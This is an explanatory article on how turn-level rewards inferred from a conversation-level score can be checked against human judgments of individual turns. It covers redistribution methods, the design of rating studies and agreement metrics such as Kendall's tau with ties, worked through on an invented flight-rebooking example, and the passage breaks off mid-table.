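# Checking inferred turn rewards against human judgments of individual turns

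## What is a redistributed turn reward, and why does it need checking?

A redistributed turn reward is the share of a conversation's overall score that a training method assigns to one message in that conversation. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to train dialogue agents, which are programs that tutor, take bookings, give advice or chat over many exchanges, and are now mostly built on large language models. After the agent acts, it receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In conversation, the agent usually receives this number only once, at the end.

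A *conversation-level label* is one score or preference for a whole dialogue. A *turn* is one message by the agent being trained, judged in the context of the messages before it. A *redistribution method* is any procedure that converts the label into a reward for each turn, called its *turn credit*. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem credit assignment. It predates language models, but they have made it an active research area. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of work from January 2024 to July 2026, counts 56 core methods for language models.

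### Why the score comes once, and why that is too little

It is easier for people to say how a conversation went than to grade every message in it. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) worked with CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video conversations averaging 31 minutes. Participants reported in a survey afterwards how positive or negative they had felt during the conversation, and that single answer is the label for the whole conversation. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a simulated customer supplies the score, which depends on whether the agent resolved the issue and on the customer's mood at the end. The label can also be a ranking of one entire conversation against another, as in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024).

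Labels for single turns cost far more. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the 800,000 human labels used to train one reward model for steps in mathematics problems. They argue that dialogue is also harder to label because the quality of a message halfway through a conversation, unlike the correctness of a step of algebra, is often ambiguous, and raters need a rubric written for the task.

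The simplest way to train on a conversation-level label is to give every turn the full label as its reward. A blunder in a successful conversation then gets the same reward as the message that saved it, and a good message in a failed conversation gets the same low reward as the rest. These errors should average out over enough conversations, since blunders occur more often in failed ones, but this takes a great deal of data. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotion management in dialogue, objects that a single final reward "cannot tell which turn helped or hurt the interaction". *MICA* (2026), on emotional-support dialogue, makes the same criticism of methods that collapse a dialogue into one reward.

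A redistribution method infers turn rewards from a label for the whole conversation. Some other systems get turn rewards without dividing such a label. *EIBench* reuses the changes that its simulator makes to the user's emotional state after each reply as rewards, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* scores each turn against written principles.

### A flight to rebook

The running example is a short invented conversation in which an agent sends four messages to help a customer rebook a flight. In turn 1 it asks which booking the customer means, and in turn 2 it finds the right flight. In turn 3 it states a wrong fee, and in turn 4 it corrects the fee and confirms the new booking. People who read the conversation rate the four turns 3, 5, 1 and 4 out of 5. The customer rates only the conversation as a whole and gives it a 4.

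A redistribution method receives the text and the 4. It does not receive the ratings of the turns.

### How the methods divide the label

In the formulas below, $R$ is the label, $T$ the number of turns, $h_t$ the conversation before turn $t$, $a_t$ the agent's message at turn $t$, and $r_t$ the credit given to that turn.

The most direct approach treats the label as a sum and fits the parts by least squares. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, worked out the idea for agents that learn only the total reward of each attempt. A reward model with parameters $\theta$ reads each turn in its context and outputs a number, and training minimises the squared gap between the label and the sum of those numbers:

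$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(h_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The method assumes that the label is roughly a sum of the turn rewards. This assumption is natural for the distance a robot has run, but it is a modelling choice for a customer's satisfaction, because one rude message may spoil nine helpful ones.

Least squares is expensive for long conversations, since every update has to run the reward model over every turn. Randomized return decomposition (RRD), which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, introduced for simulated robots, draws a random set $I$ of $K$ turns and scales their sum up to the length of the conversation:

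$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I} r_\theta(h_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

If the credits within a conversation differ widely, a small sample of turns estimates their sum badly and the loss rises. Ren and colleagues prove that the sampled loss equals the original least-squares loss plus a penalty on the variance of the credits within each conversation. The penalty vanishes when $K=T$, while at $K=1$ the model has to predict an equal share of the label from each turn alone. Lee and colleagues applied RRD to dialogue in a method called GELI, which adds a second training signal from the listener's facial expression.

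RUDDER, from Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, goes through prediction instead. A network reads the conversation as it unfolds and predicts the final label after every turn. Let $g_t$ be the prediction after turn $t$, with $g_0=0$. The credit of a turn is the change in the prediction:

$$r_t=g_t-g_{t-1},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=g_T$$

The intermediate predictions cancel when the credits are summed. If the last prediction misses the true label, adding $R-g_T$ at the end makes up the difference. Suppose the predictions for the flight conversation run 0, 4, 3, 4. The credits are then 0, 4, −1 and 1, because finding the flight raised the expected score, the wrong fee lowered it, and correcting the fee restored it. With a perfect predictor, these differences are the ideal redistribution in the sense that no expected reward remains to be collected later. With an imperfect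 one, every error that shifts the prediction becomes part of some turn's credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues themselves warn of such spurious rewards. Prediction differences can also favour late turns.

Later work applies the idea outside dialogue. *TRACE* (2026) credits each turn of a tool-using agent with the change in estimated value since the previous turn. The total likewise depends only on the first and last estimates, so an agent gains nothing by adding redundant steps. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) apply RUDDER's principle to the written reasoning of language models. They credit each segment with the change in the probability that the model itself gives to a reference answer and solution, so they need no separate predictor.

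At the other extreme stands the equal share. Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), from Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, gives a turn the average label of all the conversations in which it occurs:

$$r(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid (h,a)\ \text{occurs in the conversation}\big]$$

Gangwani and colleagues call this "non-committal" credit assignment, a sensible default when nothing is known about which step mattered. In a small grid world, the same position and move recur in thousands of episodes, so the averages for different position-move pairs soon differ. In open conversation, the same message with the same history hardly ever recurs, so each average covers one conversation and every turn in it gets the same reward. If the rewards are scaled to sum to the label, each of the four turns in the flight conversation gets 1. A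 neural network trained on these rewards can still learn to favour messages typical of successful conversations, because it generalises across similar messages.

Implicit process rewards come from a different tradition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a language model $\pi_\phi$ on labels for whole answers to mathematics problems and compare it with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Where the trained model makes a piece of text more probable than the reference model does, that piece earns a positive reward. Wang and colleagues add up these values over the tokens of a turn (the word fragments that a language model processes):

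$$\rho_t=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{|a_t|}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_{t,i}\mid h_t,a_{t,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_{t,i}\mid h_t,a_{t,<i})}$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th token of the message, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and the history $h_t$ includes the user's latest message. Wang and colleagues sum over the turn because the values of single tokens fluctuated between training steps, even on words like "with" and "please". Training compares only the total over all turns with the label, and a high total should go with a good outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use no scores at this stage. They train on pairs of whole trajectories, including simulated social dialogues, so that the preferred trajectory has the higher total, and they use an earlier snapshot of the agent as the reference model.

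To support the approach, Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of the log-ratios up to a given step equals $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, where $r$ is the reward of the complete answer and the expectation is over the reference model's possible continuations. This doesn't guarantee correct credit, because $r$ is the reward that the trained model itself encodes, and the identity holds for a badly trained model as well as for a good one. The proof relates the log-ratios to the model's own total reward, but whether that total reflects what people value depends on the training.

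Raw implicit rewards need not add up to the label, and Wang and colleagues found that their scale drifted during training. Their normalised variant therefore divides the label explicitly, with a temperature $\eta$ that sets how sharply the shares differ:

$$r_t=R\cdot\frac{\exp(\rho_t/\eta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(\rho_j/\eta)}$$

A very high temperature makes the shares nearly equal again, and a very low one gives nearly all the reward to a single turn. Because all the weights are positive, if the flight conversation has a label of 4, the turn with the wrong fee must receive some positive reward, however damaging it was.

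Another approach simply asks a language model for the division. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3-mini the full transcript together with the final score. The prompt instructs it to spread the score over one speaker's utterances, with positive, negative or zero values for the utterances that mattered, and demands that the values satisfy

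$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=R$$

This is a request in a prompt, and nothing in the procedure enforces it. A variant adds descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice to the transcript. In both cases, a much smaller model then learns to reproduce the numbers from the text up to and including each utterance, and its outputs are the rewards used to train the agent. Checking the method therefore means checking both the division that o3-mini wrote with the whole conversation in view and the smaller model's imitation of it.

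### Three allocations, one total

Three ways of dividing the flight conversation's label illustrate the difficulty. The first gives every turn an equal share, the second uses the prediction differences worked out above, and the third gives later turns steadily larger shares.

| | Turn 1: asks which booking | Turn 2: finds the right flight | Turn 3: states a wrong fee | Turn 4: corrects and confirms | Sum |
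|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Follows the content | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Rises with position | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Human rating of the turn | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | |

All three allocations sum to 4, so each has zero squared error against the label. Swapping the credits of turns 2 and 3 in the second row would give 4 to the turn with the wrong fee and −1 to the turn with the right flight, and the error would still be zero. The loss depends only on the sum of the turn rewards, so agreement with the label cannot show which allocation is right.

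RUDDER also leaves open how the total is divided among turns. Predictions of 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 and 4 would yield the third row as validly as predictions of 0, 4, 3 and 4 yield the second. Training on preferences between conversations doesn't settle the division either, since a preference constrains only the difference between two totals.

Lee and colleagues report this error as one of two automatic measures of their reward functions, alongside a check against the listener's facial expression, and the later work with o3-mini follows them. The error is useful because if the summed turn rewards fail to predict the labels of new conversations, the individual rewards can hardly be a sound division of those labels. But it is uninformative for methods that divide the label by construction, such as equal shares and normalised implicit rewards, because their sums match the label perfectly whatever the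 method has learned.

A reward model learns from many conversations, so it cannot allocate each one's score independently. If the same booking dialogue appeared elsewhere with the correct fee and a label of 5, the comparison would push the model somewhat toward a lower reward for turn 3. But such matching conversations are rare, and so are labels. CANDOR conversations average 159 turns, according to *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition*, and each supplies at most one score per participant. With so few labels, some solutions fit them but are of little use for guiding the agent, which is why Ren and colleagues call the least-squares problem "ill-posed".

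RRD's variance penalty breaks the tie between the three allocations, but it ranks the one that follows the content last. With two of the four turns in each sample, the penalty on this conversation is 0 for equal shares, about 1.1 for the rising allocation and about 18.7 for the one that follows the content. This preference for smooth rewards isn't evidence of how much each turn contributed, though it can still help training, as it did in most of the simulated locomotion tasks that Ren and colleagues tried.

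How a reward is divided among turns can affect what a dialogue agent learns, even when the total is right. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a redistribution that preserves the total of every episode leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, so a poor one slows learning without misdirecting it. But the theorem applies to agents that maximise the sum of rewards over the whole episode, and dialogue training often works differently. GELI maximises the expected reward of a single generated utterance, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. One variant that Wang and colleagues test compares a turn's credit with that of the same-numbered turn in other conversations that began from the same prompt. In set-ups like these, a turn's credit directly decides whether the agent learns to repeat it. Under the rising allocation, the turn with the wrong fee receives 1.2 and the turn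 with the right flight receives 0.8.

Evidence about the division has to come from outside the label. Turn credit is *faithful* when it matches a stated reference, such as human judgment of the individual turns. The readers rated turn 2 highest, then turns 4, 1 and 3. The second allocation has the same order, the rising one ranks the turn with the wrong fee second, and equal shares give no order. The ratings add up to 13, so only their order or relative size can be compared with shares of 4. The ratings must also be held out, meaning that nobody used them to train or tune the method. Otherwise, the method may agree with them only because it has learned the answers.

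A researcher can also insert a turn whose quality is known in advance. For example, they can take a conversation in which the agent quoted the correct fee, change it to a wrong one, and check whether that turn's credit falls.

The remaining reference is a measured causal effect. To measure the effect of turn 3, researchers can continue the conversation many times from just before it and many times from just after it, then compare the average final labels. Research on mathematical reasoning routinely uses such continuations, but it needs many of them. Yuan and colleagues count 80 generated solutions per problem for ten steps with eight continuations each. In dialogue, every continuation also needs a user. Real customers won't repeat the same conversation dozens of times, so a simulator usually has to play the user, and the experiment then measures the turn's effect on the simulated customer.

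## What should people be asked to judge about a turn?

The readers who gave the turns in the flight conversation ratings of 3, 5, 1 and 4 were asked how good each message was, given the conversation so far. Other reasonable questions would produce different ratings, so the rewards from a redistribution method can match the answers to one question but not those to another.

### Four possible targets

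*Turn quality* is how good a message is in its context, regardless of what happens afterwards. *Turn contribution* is how much the message raised or lowered the final outcome, compared with where the conversation stood before it. *Momentary satisfaction* is how the user feels on receiving the message. The *replacement effect* is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome with another message in its place, so it is undefined until someone specifies the other message.

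Two more details about the flight conversation show how the four differ. The fee stated in turn 3 was lower than the real one, and the customer had no way of knowing that. If the fee had been right from the start, the customer would have rated the conversation 5 instead of 4.

| | Turn 1: asks which booking | Turn 2: finds the right flight | Turn 3: states a wrong fee | Turn 4: corrects and confirms |
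|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated by readers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Contribution, as change in the expected label | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Customer's satisfaction at that moment | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Replacement effect, against a skilled human agent's usual message | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The customer likes turn 3 because the fee is low. Satisfaction drops at turn 4, when the agent rightly corrects the fee and the price goes up. Turn 2 contributes most, but a skilled human would have found the flight too, so replacing turn 2 with that person's message would have changed nothing. The replacement effect depends on which alternative message is used. If the alternative to turn 4 had confirmed the booking without correcting the fee, and the customer had then found the true price on the bill and given a 1, turn 4 would have a replacement effect of +3. When the alternative is the agent's own usual message,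 the replacement effect is close to the contribution.

Turn 4 is a good turn, but it contributes only by repairing the mistake in turn 3. Suppose the wrong fee had been so outrageous that the customer was about to hang up, and the expected scores had been 0, 4, 0, 4 instead of 0, 4, 3, 4. The contributions would then be 0, 4, −4 and 4, so turn 4 would tie with turn 2, even though its wording hasn't changed and a reader has no reason to rate it differently. In a conversation without mistakes, an equally good confirmation might contribute almost nothing, because the outcome was already safe.

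Even a method that measured contribution perfectly would therefore disagree with quality ratings in these cases. Poor agreement with those ratings doesn't prove that a method assigns credit wrongly, and good agreement supports only the claim that the method tracks quality.

### A score for a turn and credit for a turn

In *TCPO*, Liao, Chen and Tang (2026) draw the same distinction for language models that get several attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, or that operate simulated apps. A program checks each attempt and gives the turn a score between 0 and 1. They argue that credit should describe what the turn changed, whereas this score describes only the current output. An attempt may score highly only because it repeats a solution that the model had already found.

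Turning scores into credit requires a point of comparison, and Liao and colleagues use three. They compare each attempt with the best earlier one. If $s_t$ is the score of attempt $t$, its progress is

$$\Delta_t=\max\Big(0,\; s_t-\max_{j<t}s_j\Big)$$

After a success, the model also earns credit for keeping the solution intact and loses credit for breaking it. When an attempt before the first success brings no progress, the method compares the best later score with the average for similar attempts at the same problem. For the attempts to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the method also generates eight alternatives from the same history and compares their immediate scores.

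Looking ahead would be risky in the flight conversation because it ended successfully, and turn 3 could get credit for the correction made in turn 4. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reduce it by comparing the turn with the alternatives. But that comparison stops after one turn, so it misses benefits that appear later.

The choice of comparison affected training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on raw turn scores solved 59.0% of problems on a mathematics test, where a problem counted as solved if any of eight runs succeeded. Using the change from the previous score gave 59.8%, comparing with the best earlier score gave 62.2%, and using all three comparisons together gave 65.2%. The gain on coding problems was smaller, from 30.3% to 32.2%. These results measure what the model learned, and no human judged whether the credit went to the right turns.

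A human quality rating is a score in this sense, while a redistributed reward is meant as credit. To bring the two closer, researchers can ask raters after every turn how the whole interaction has gone so far, and treat the change between successive ratings as the turn's contribution. Spoken dialogue researchers call this running rating Interaction Quality.

People may find it hard to rate the interaction so far consistently. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight users pursued 30 set goals with Amazon's Alexa. They rated single responses for half of the goals and the interaction so far for the other half, and outside raters then labelled the same turns. For single responses, the outside raters' scores correlated at 0.94 with one another and 0.76 with the users' scores. For the interaction so far, the correlations were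 0.26 and 0.36. A later account of the study, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), reports them as 0.20 and 0.32. The set-up favoured ratings of single responses, since six of the eight Alexa domains involved single-turn requests. The two kinds of rating also covered different goals. Still, weak agreement on running ratings is a serious problem for judging a turn by the change between them, because each change includes the errors of two ratings.

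### The user or an outside reader

Users know what they wanted, but they judge by their own standards. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 115 native Chinese speakers, many of them students, who planned recipes, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill with AI assistants. After each conversation, the participants rated every assistant turn from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied, with no obvious better response), which produced 8,060 rated turns in 1,833 conversations.

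The average rating was 4.23, and only 16% of turns scored 3 or lower. Conversations averaged 4.4 assistant turns, so if low ratings fell at random, nearly half of the conversations would contain none. Low ratings probably cluster in bad conversations, which would make the share with none even higher. Conversations without a low rating are of little use for testing whether a method can find the weak turn.

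Wang, Guo and colleagues then tested how well automatic judges predict these ratings. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors most and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best judge without information about the user reached 0.20. A judge built on the same language model reached 0.36 when it received a summary of the user's ratings on other kinds of task and adjusted its scores to that user's habits. Reusing the user's rating of a similar earlier turn gave 0.30.

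Much of what these judges could predict therefore seems to be how each person uses the scale. This matters less when checking turn credit, because a person who rates generously raises the scores of all the turns in a conversation without changing their order. Differences in taste are harder to remove. A user who wants short answers and one who wants every detail may rank the same turns in opposite orders. Only the user rated each turn, so the data can't be used to measure how closely two people would agree. That agreement determines the noise ceiling, the highest agreement that any method could reach.

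Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared users' ratings with those of outsiders. In a laboratory study, 38 users rated their satisfaction during 128 calls to a bus information system. Advanced students of computer science and engineering later listened to the recordings and rated them from the caller's point of view. The two groups agreed moderately over 2,897 exchanges, with a weighted kappa of 0.5 and a rank correlation of 0.66. Ultes and colleagues recommend outside raters in general, noting that rating during a call is expensive and disturbs the dialogue. But every call started at the top rating of 5 and moved from there, so two raters could agree that a call went badly and still disagree about which exchange made it go badly.

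An outside reader may misjudge what the user needed, and a user may not notice a factual error. Paying people to play the user adds another bias, because they may not care about the result. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a paid caller who asked a restaurant system for Eritrean food. When the system asked whether the caller wanted any kind of food, the caller said yes.

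### How much of the conversation to show

Raters who see too little of a conversation tend to be generous. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, took system responses from 40 conversations about film recommendations and asked crowdworkers to label them with none, part or all of the earlier dialogue. Three workers labelled each response for relevance to the user's request, and three labelled it for usefulness to the user. The usefulness raters also saw the user's next message. Agreement, again measured by kappa, depended on both the context and the question:

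| Earlier dialogue shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

When workers couldn't see the earlier dialogue, they rated more responses as relevant and useful, apparently because they had no evidence to the contrary. Seeing the full dialogue helped them agree on relevance but made usefulness more ambiguous. For example, when the system recommended a film the user had already mentioned and the user promised to watch it, some raters penalised the repetition while others followed the user's reaction.

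Labels could also be unstable even when raters agreed. Raters without the earlier dialogue agreed fairly well on usefulness, but only 15% of their labels matched those from raters with the full dialogue. Random labels on a three-point scale would match about a third of the time, so the added context probably shifted ratings in a consistent direction. With only 40 conversations, the figures are rough. Raters agreed most on both questions (0.75 and 0.71) when they saw the user's first stated preference instead of the dialogue, but this shortcut suits conversations in which the user wants the same thing throughout.

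The user's next reply can also affect how people judge a turn. Eskenazi and colleagues took 30 exchanges from each of four dialogue collections and rated the system's message both with and without that reply. Seeing the reply raised kappa in all four collections, from 0.36 to 0.62 in one and from 0.17 to 0.35 in another. If we treat the ratings made with the reply as correct, those made without it were too high in 35% of cases and too low in 19%. The raters were the paper's authors, who expected the reply to help.

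But seeing the user's reply also shifts what raters judge, from the quality of the turn to the user's satisfaction. In one of their examples, a system gives a clear answer about how hard a climb is, and the user responds by asking what the system did last week. The message was rated 5 without that reply and 3 with it. The answer was no worse, but the raters now knew that the user had lost interest.

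For the flight conversation, a reader who stops at turn 3 can't tell that the fee is wrong. Showing turn 4 would reveal the error, but also that the agent fixed it, which may make the reader more forgiving. A researcher who wants quality ratings should give readers the correct fee and hide the turns after turn 3. Ratings of contribution require showing the ending, because readers can't otherwise judge how a turn affected it.

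The wording of a rating scale can make a turn's label depend on earlier turns, even when raters can't see later ones. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), outside raters judged the user's satisfaction before reading the user's next message. Their instructions were to give a 5 only if the system met the request completely and efficiently, and a 4 if it took extra turns. A message that solves the problem can therefore lose a point because earlier messages caused delays.

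### Whether raters know the final score

If raters know the conversation-level label, their judgments may match the method's credit only because both follow that label. A rater who learns that the customer gave a 4 out of 5 may rate every turn a little higher, which inflates the correlation when researchers pool turns from many conversations. The rater may also look for a turn to blame for the missing point, which changes how turns rank within the conversation.

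Raters move towards verdicts they are shown. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), raters first judged a response from the dialogue alone, then saw the problems the language model GPT-4 had found and could revise their rating. Their ratings moved closer to the model's, with large differences between individuals. Siro and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Santhanam and colleagues, in which raters who saw a number as a reference gave ratings close to it. Neither study showed raters the final score of a conversation, but it seems likely that seeing one would influence them in a similar way.

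Hiding the score from outside readers is easy. If the same people must also rate the whole dialogue, it can help to ask about the turns first. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), raters labelled individual turns before they rated the dialogue, and couldn't go back to change the labels. It is harder to hide the outcome from users who rate their own conversations. In the data of Wang, Guo and colleagues, participants rated their turns after the conversation had ended, so they knew how it had turned out, and people tend to give the end of an experience extra weight.

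### Ratings, pairs, or the best and worst turn

Absolute ratings are simple to collect, but people apply very different thresholds. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged how natural 421 user messages sounded. One annotator called 11.9% of their messages natural, while another called all of theirs natural. Kappa was only 0.057, partly because most messages fell into one category, which lowers kappa even when raters often agree. The study covered user messages, so it doesn't show how much thresholds differ for agent turns.

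*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that five independent raters of model responses in conversation all agreed on about a quarter of the items. Even on these items, an automatic judge's agreement with the human label was 0.63 on the full rating scale and 0.93 on a two-way choice. Using fewer categories makes agreement easier but hides the difference between a weak turn and a disastrous one.

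Asking raters which of two messages is better removes the need for a personal threshold. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), five crowdworkers compared two responses, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. This works well for two possible replies to the same message. Raters are then judging whether to replace one turn with another, but only by how good the replies look, not by how the conversation would have ended. Comparing turns from the same conversation is closer to the ranking a redistribution method has to produce, but raters then have to compare unlike things. They may prefer the message that finds a flight to an earlier clarifying question, even when the flight couldn't have been found without that question.

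Asking readers to name the best and worst turn takes less effort and concentrates on the turns where wrong credit would do the most damage. It doesn't cover the turns in between, and readers must fault a turn even in a flawless conversation unless they can answer "none". It also matters whether "worst" means the poorest message or the one that caused the failure. In *Mind the Goal* (2025), human experts and language models disagreed in 13% of dialogues on turn quality or on where one user goal ended and the next began, and in 17% on the root cause of a failure. This small difference is consistent with causes being harder to judge than quality, though the paper attributes the disagreements to unclear guidelines.

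A study can collect both quality and contribution judgments from the same readers if it asks for quality first. The readers rate each agent message as the dialogue unfolds, with the facts they need to spot errors but without the final score. The study should instruct them to judge the turn and not the session, as *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (2020) did. Once these ratings are locked, the readers see the whole conversation and name the turn that helped the outcome most and the one that hurt it most. In the version of the flight conversation where the customer nearly hangs up, they might rate turn 2 as the best message but name turn 4 as the one that saved the booking.

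## How many turns must be labelled, and how is agreement scored?

Testing inferred turn rewards takes far fewer labels than training on human labels would, because readers need to judge only a sample of turns. But the same method can look good or useless depending on which turns they judge and how agreement is scored.

### Choosing the turns

The researcher should set aside whole conversations rather than single turns. If someone tunes a method on the ratings of turns 1 and 2 of the flight conversation and tests it on turns 3 and 4, the tuning has already used information about how this booking went and how generous its readers are. Labelling two separate groups of conversations is safer. The researcher uses one group to settle choices such as the temperature of normalised implicit rewards, and nobody looks at the other until those choices are final. Ideally, the method also hasn't trained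 on the overall labels of the test conversations, since it may assign credit differently in conversations it has memorised.

Readers can rate a sample of turns from a long conversation. A simple way to choose them is to divide each conversation into early, middle and late thirds and draw one or two turns at random from each. This spread is needed because a sample made up mostly of late turns couldn't reveal that a method favours them. Each conversation must supply at least two turns, because a single turn can't be ranked.

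The sample also needs both low-scoring and high-scoring conversations. If low ratings are as rare as in the data of Wang, Guo and colleagues, a random sample would contain few bad turns. Drawing a fixed number of conversations from each score range solves this. Stevenson (2021) explains in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* that it can also make the estimate more precise when results vary little within each range and a lot between ranges. The overall figure then needs reweighting to match ordinary traffic. For example, low-scoring conversations might be 10% of ordinary traffic but half of the sample. If the method agrees with readers on 85% of decisions in low-scoring conversations and 70% in the rest, average agreement is 77.5% in the sample but 71.5% in ordinary traffic.

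Labelling only the turns to which the method gave the most and the least credit inflates the measured agreement. If credit and ratings follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.30 over all turns, labelling only the top and bottom tenth by credit raises the correlation to 0.49. It also makes comparisons between methods unfair, because the sample contains the turns to which one of the methods gave its most extreme credit.

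### Comparing two orders

The natural comparison is between the order in which readers rank the turns of a conversation and the order in which the method ranks them. Take every pair of turns in the conversation. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that both put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, and pairwise accuracy are

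$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+D}=\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

Tau ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, with 0 expected by chance. A cruder measure is whether the turns with the most and least credit are the ones readers chose as best and worst.

The readers of the flight conversation rated its turns 3, 5, 1 and 4, which gives six pairs:

| Allocation | Pairs in the readers' order | Kendall's tau | Finds the best turn | Finds the worst turn |
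|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the content (0, 4, −1, 1) | 6 of 6 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Rises with position (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) | 3 of 6 | 0 | No | No |
| Equal shares (1, 1, 1, 1) | No order | Undefined | Tie | Tie |

The rising allocation does no better than guessing. It gets three pairs right because turn 2 was better than turn 1, and turn 4 was better than turns 1 and 3.

Checking only whether a method picks the same best and worst turns as human judges gives no credit for near misses, so a method that ranks the best turn second scores no better than one that ranks it last. Chance agreement also depends on conversation length. A random guess is right 25% of the time when picking the best of four turns and 5% of the time when picking the best of twenty, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without the conversation lengths. It helps to report results for best and worst turns separately,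 since a method may identify an excellent message but miss a harmful one.

### Ties

On a five-point scale, readers will often give two turns the same rating. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied such ties in machine translation, where researchers test automatic scoring programs by comparing their scores with those of human experts. Translations of the same sentence correspond to turns of the same conversation here. In the English–German data, the experts gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of translations, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

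Versions of Kendall's tau differ mainly in how they treat such pairs, and this can change which program scores higher. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, the human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One program gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to six pairs that the humans tied. Three versions of tau used in translation competitions leave out every pair that the humans tied, so they give the second program a perfect score and the first 0.78.

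Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that rewards correct ties. Write $T_h$ for pairs tied only in the human ratings, $T_m$ for pairs tied only in the method's scores, and $T_{hm}$ for pairs tied in both:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{eq}}=\frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

Most programs hardly ever produce exactly equal scores, so Deutsch and colleagues add tie calibration, which treats any difference below a threshold as a tie and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The best threshold didn't always carry over from one year's data to the next. For turn credit, setting the threshold on the conversations reserved for tuning is cleaner, though they defend fitting it on the test data as a fair way to compare programs.

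Whether to reward ties depends on what the readers' ties mean. Two turns that both get a 4 may be equally good, or the scale may be too coarse to separate them. If coarseness is the likelier reason, researchers can leave out the pairs that readers tied and give the method half a point for each remaining pair that it ties itself:

$$\text{accuracy}_{1/2}=\frac{C+\tfrac12 T_m}{C+D+T_m}$$

Guessing then scores 50%. But this version can't detect when a method gives very different credit to equally good turns, which would push the agent towards arbitrary preferences. Reporting both figures and the share of tied pairs covers both cases.

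In the flight conversation, equal shares score 50% under the half-point rule and 0% under $\text{acc}_{\text{eq}}$, while a standard version of Kendall's tau is undefined for them because its formula divides by zero. Researchers often drop undefined values from the average, which rewards a method for giving equal credit wherever the order is hard to judge. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by rounding a program's scores to a few levels. Its average correlation rose by a large margin as difficult sentences dropped out of the calculation. Counting undefined values as 0 removes this advantage.

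$\text{acc}_{\text{eq}}$ can also be misleading when ties are common, because a method that makes no distinctions can score close to the best one. On the English–German data, a dummy program that gave every translation the same score reached 0.534, while the best real program reached 0.605.

### Keep turns from different conversations apart

All these measures compare turns within a conversation. A study could instead pool the turns from all conversations and calculate a single correlation between credit and rating. But that correlation also rises when a method can only distinguish good conversations from bad ones, and not good turns from bad ones within a conversation. Redistribution methods can usually distinguish good conversations, because they receive or learn to predict the label for the whole conversation.

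In this invented example, the good conversation has a label of 5 and the bad one a label of 1. The method divides each label among four turns:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conversation: human rating | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
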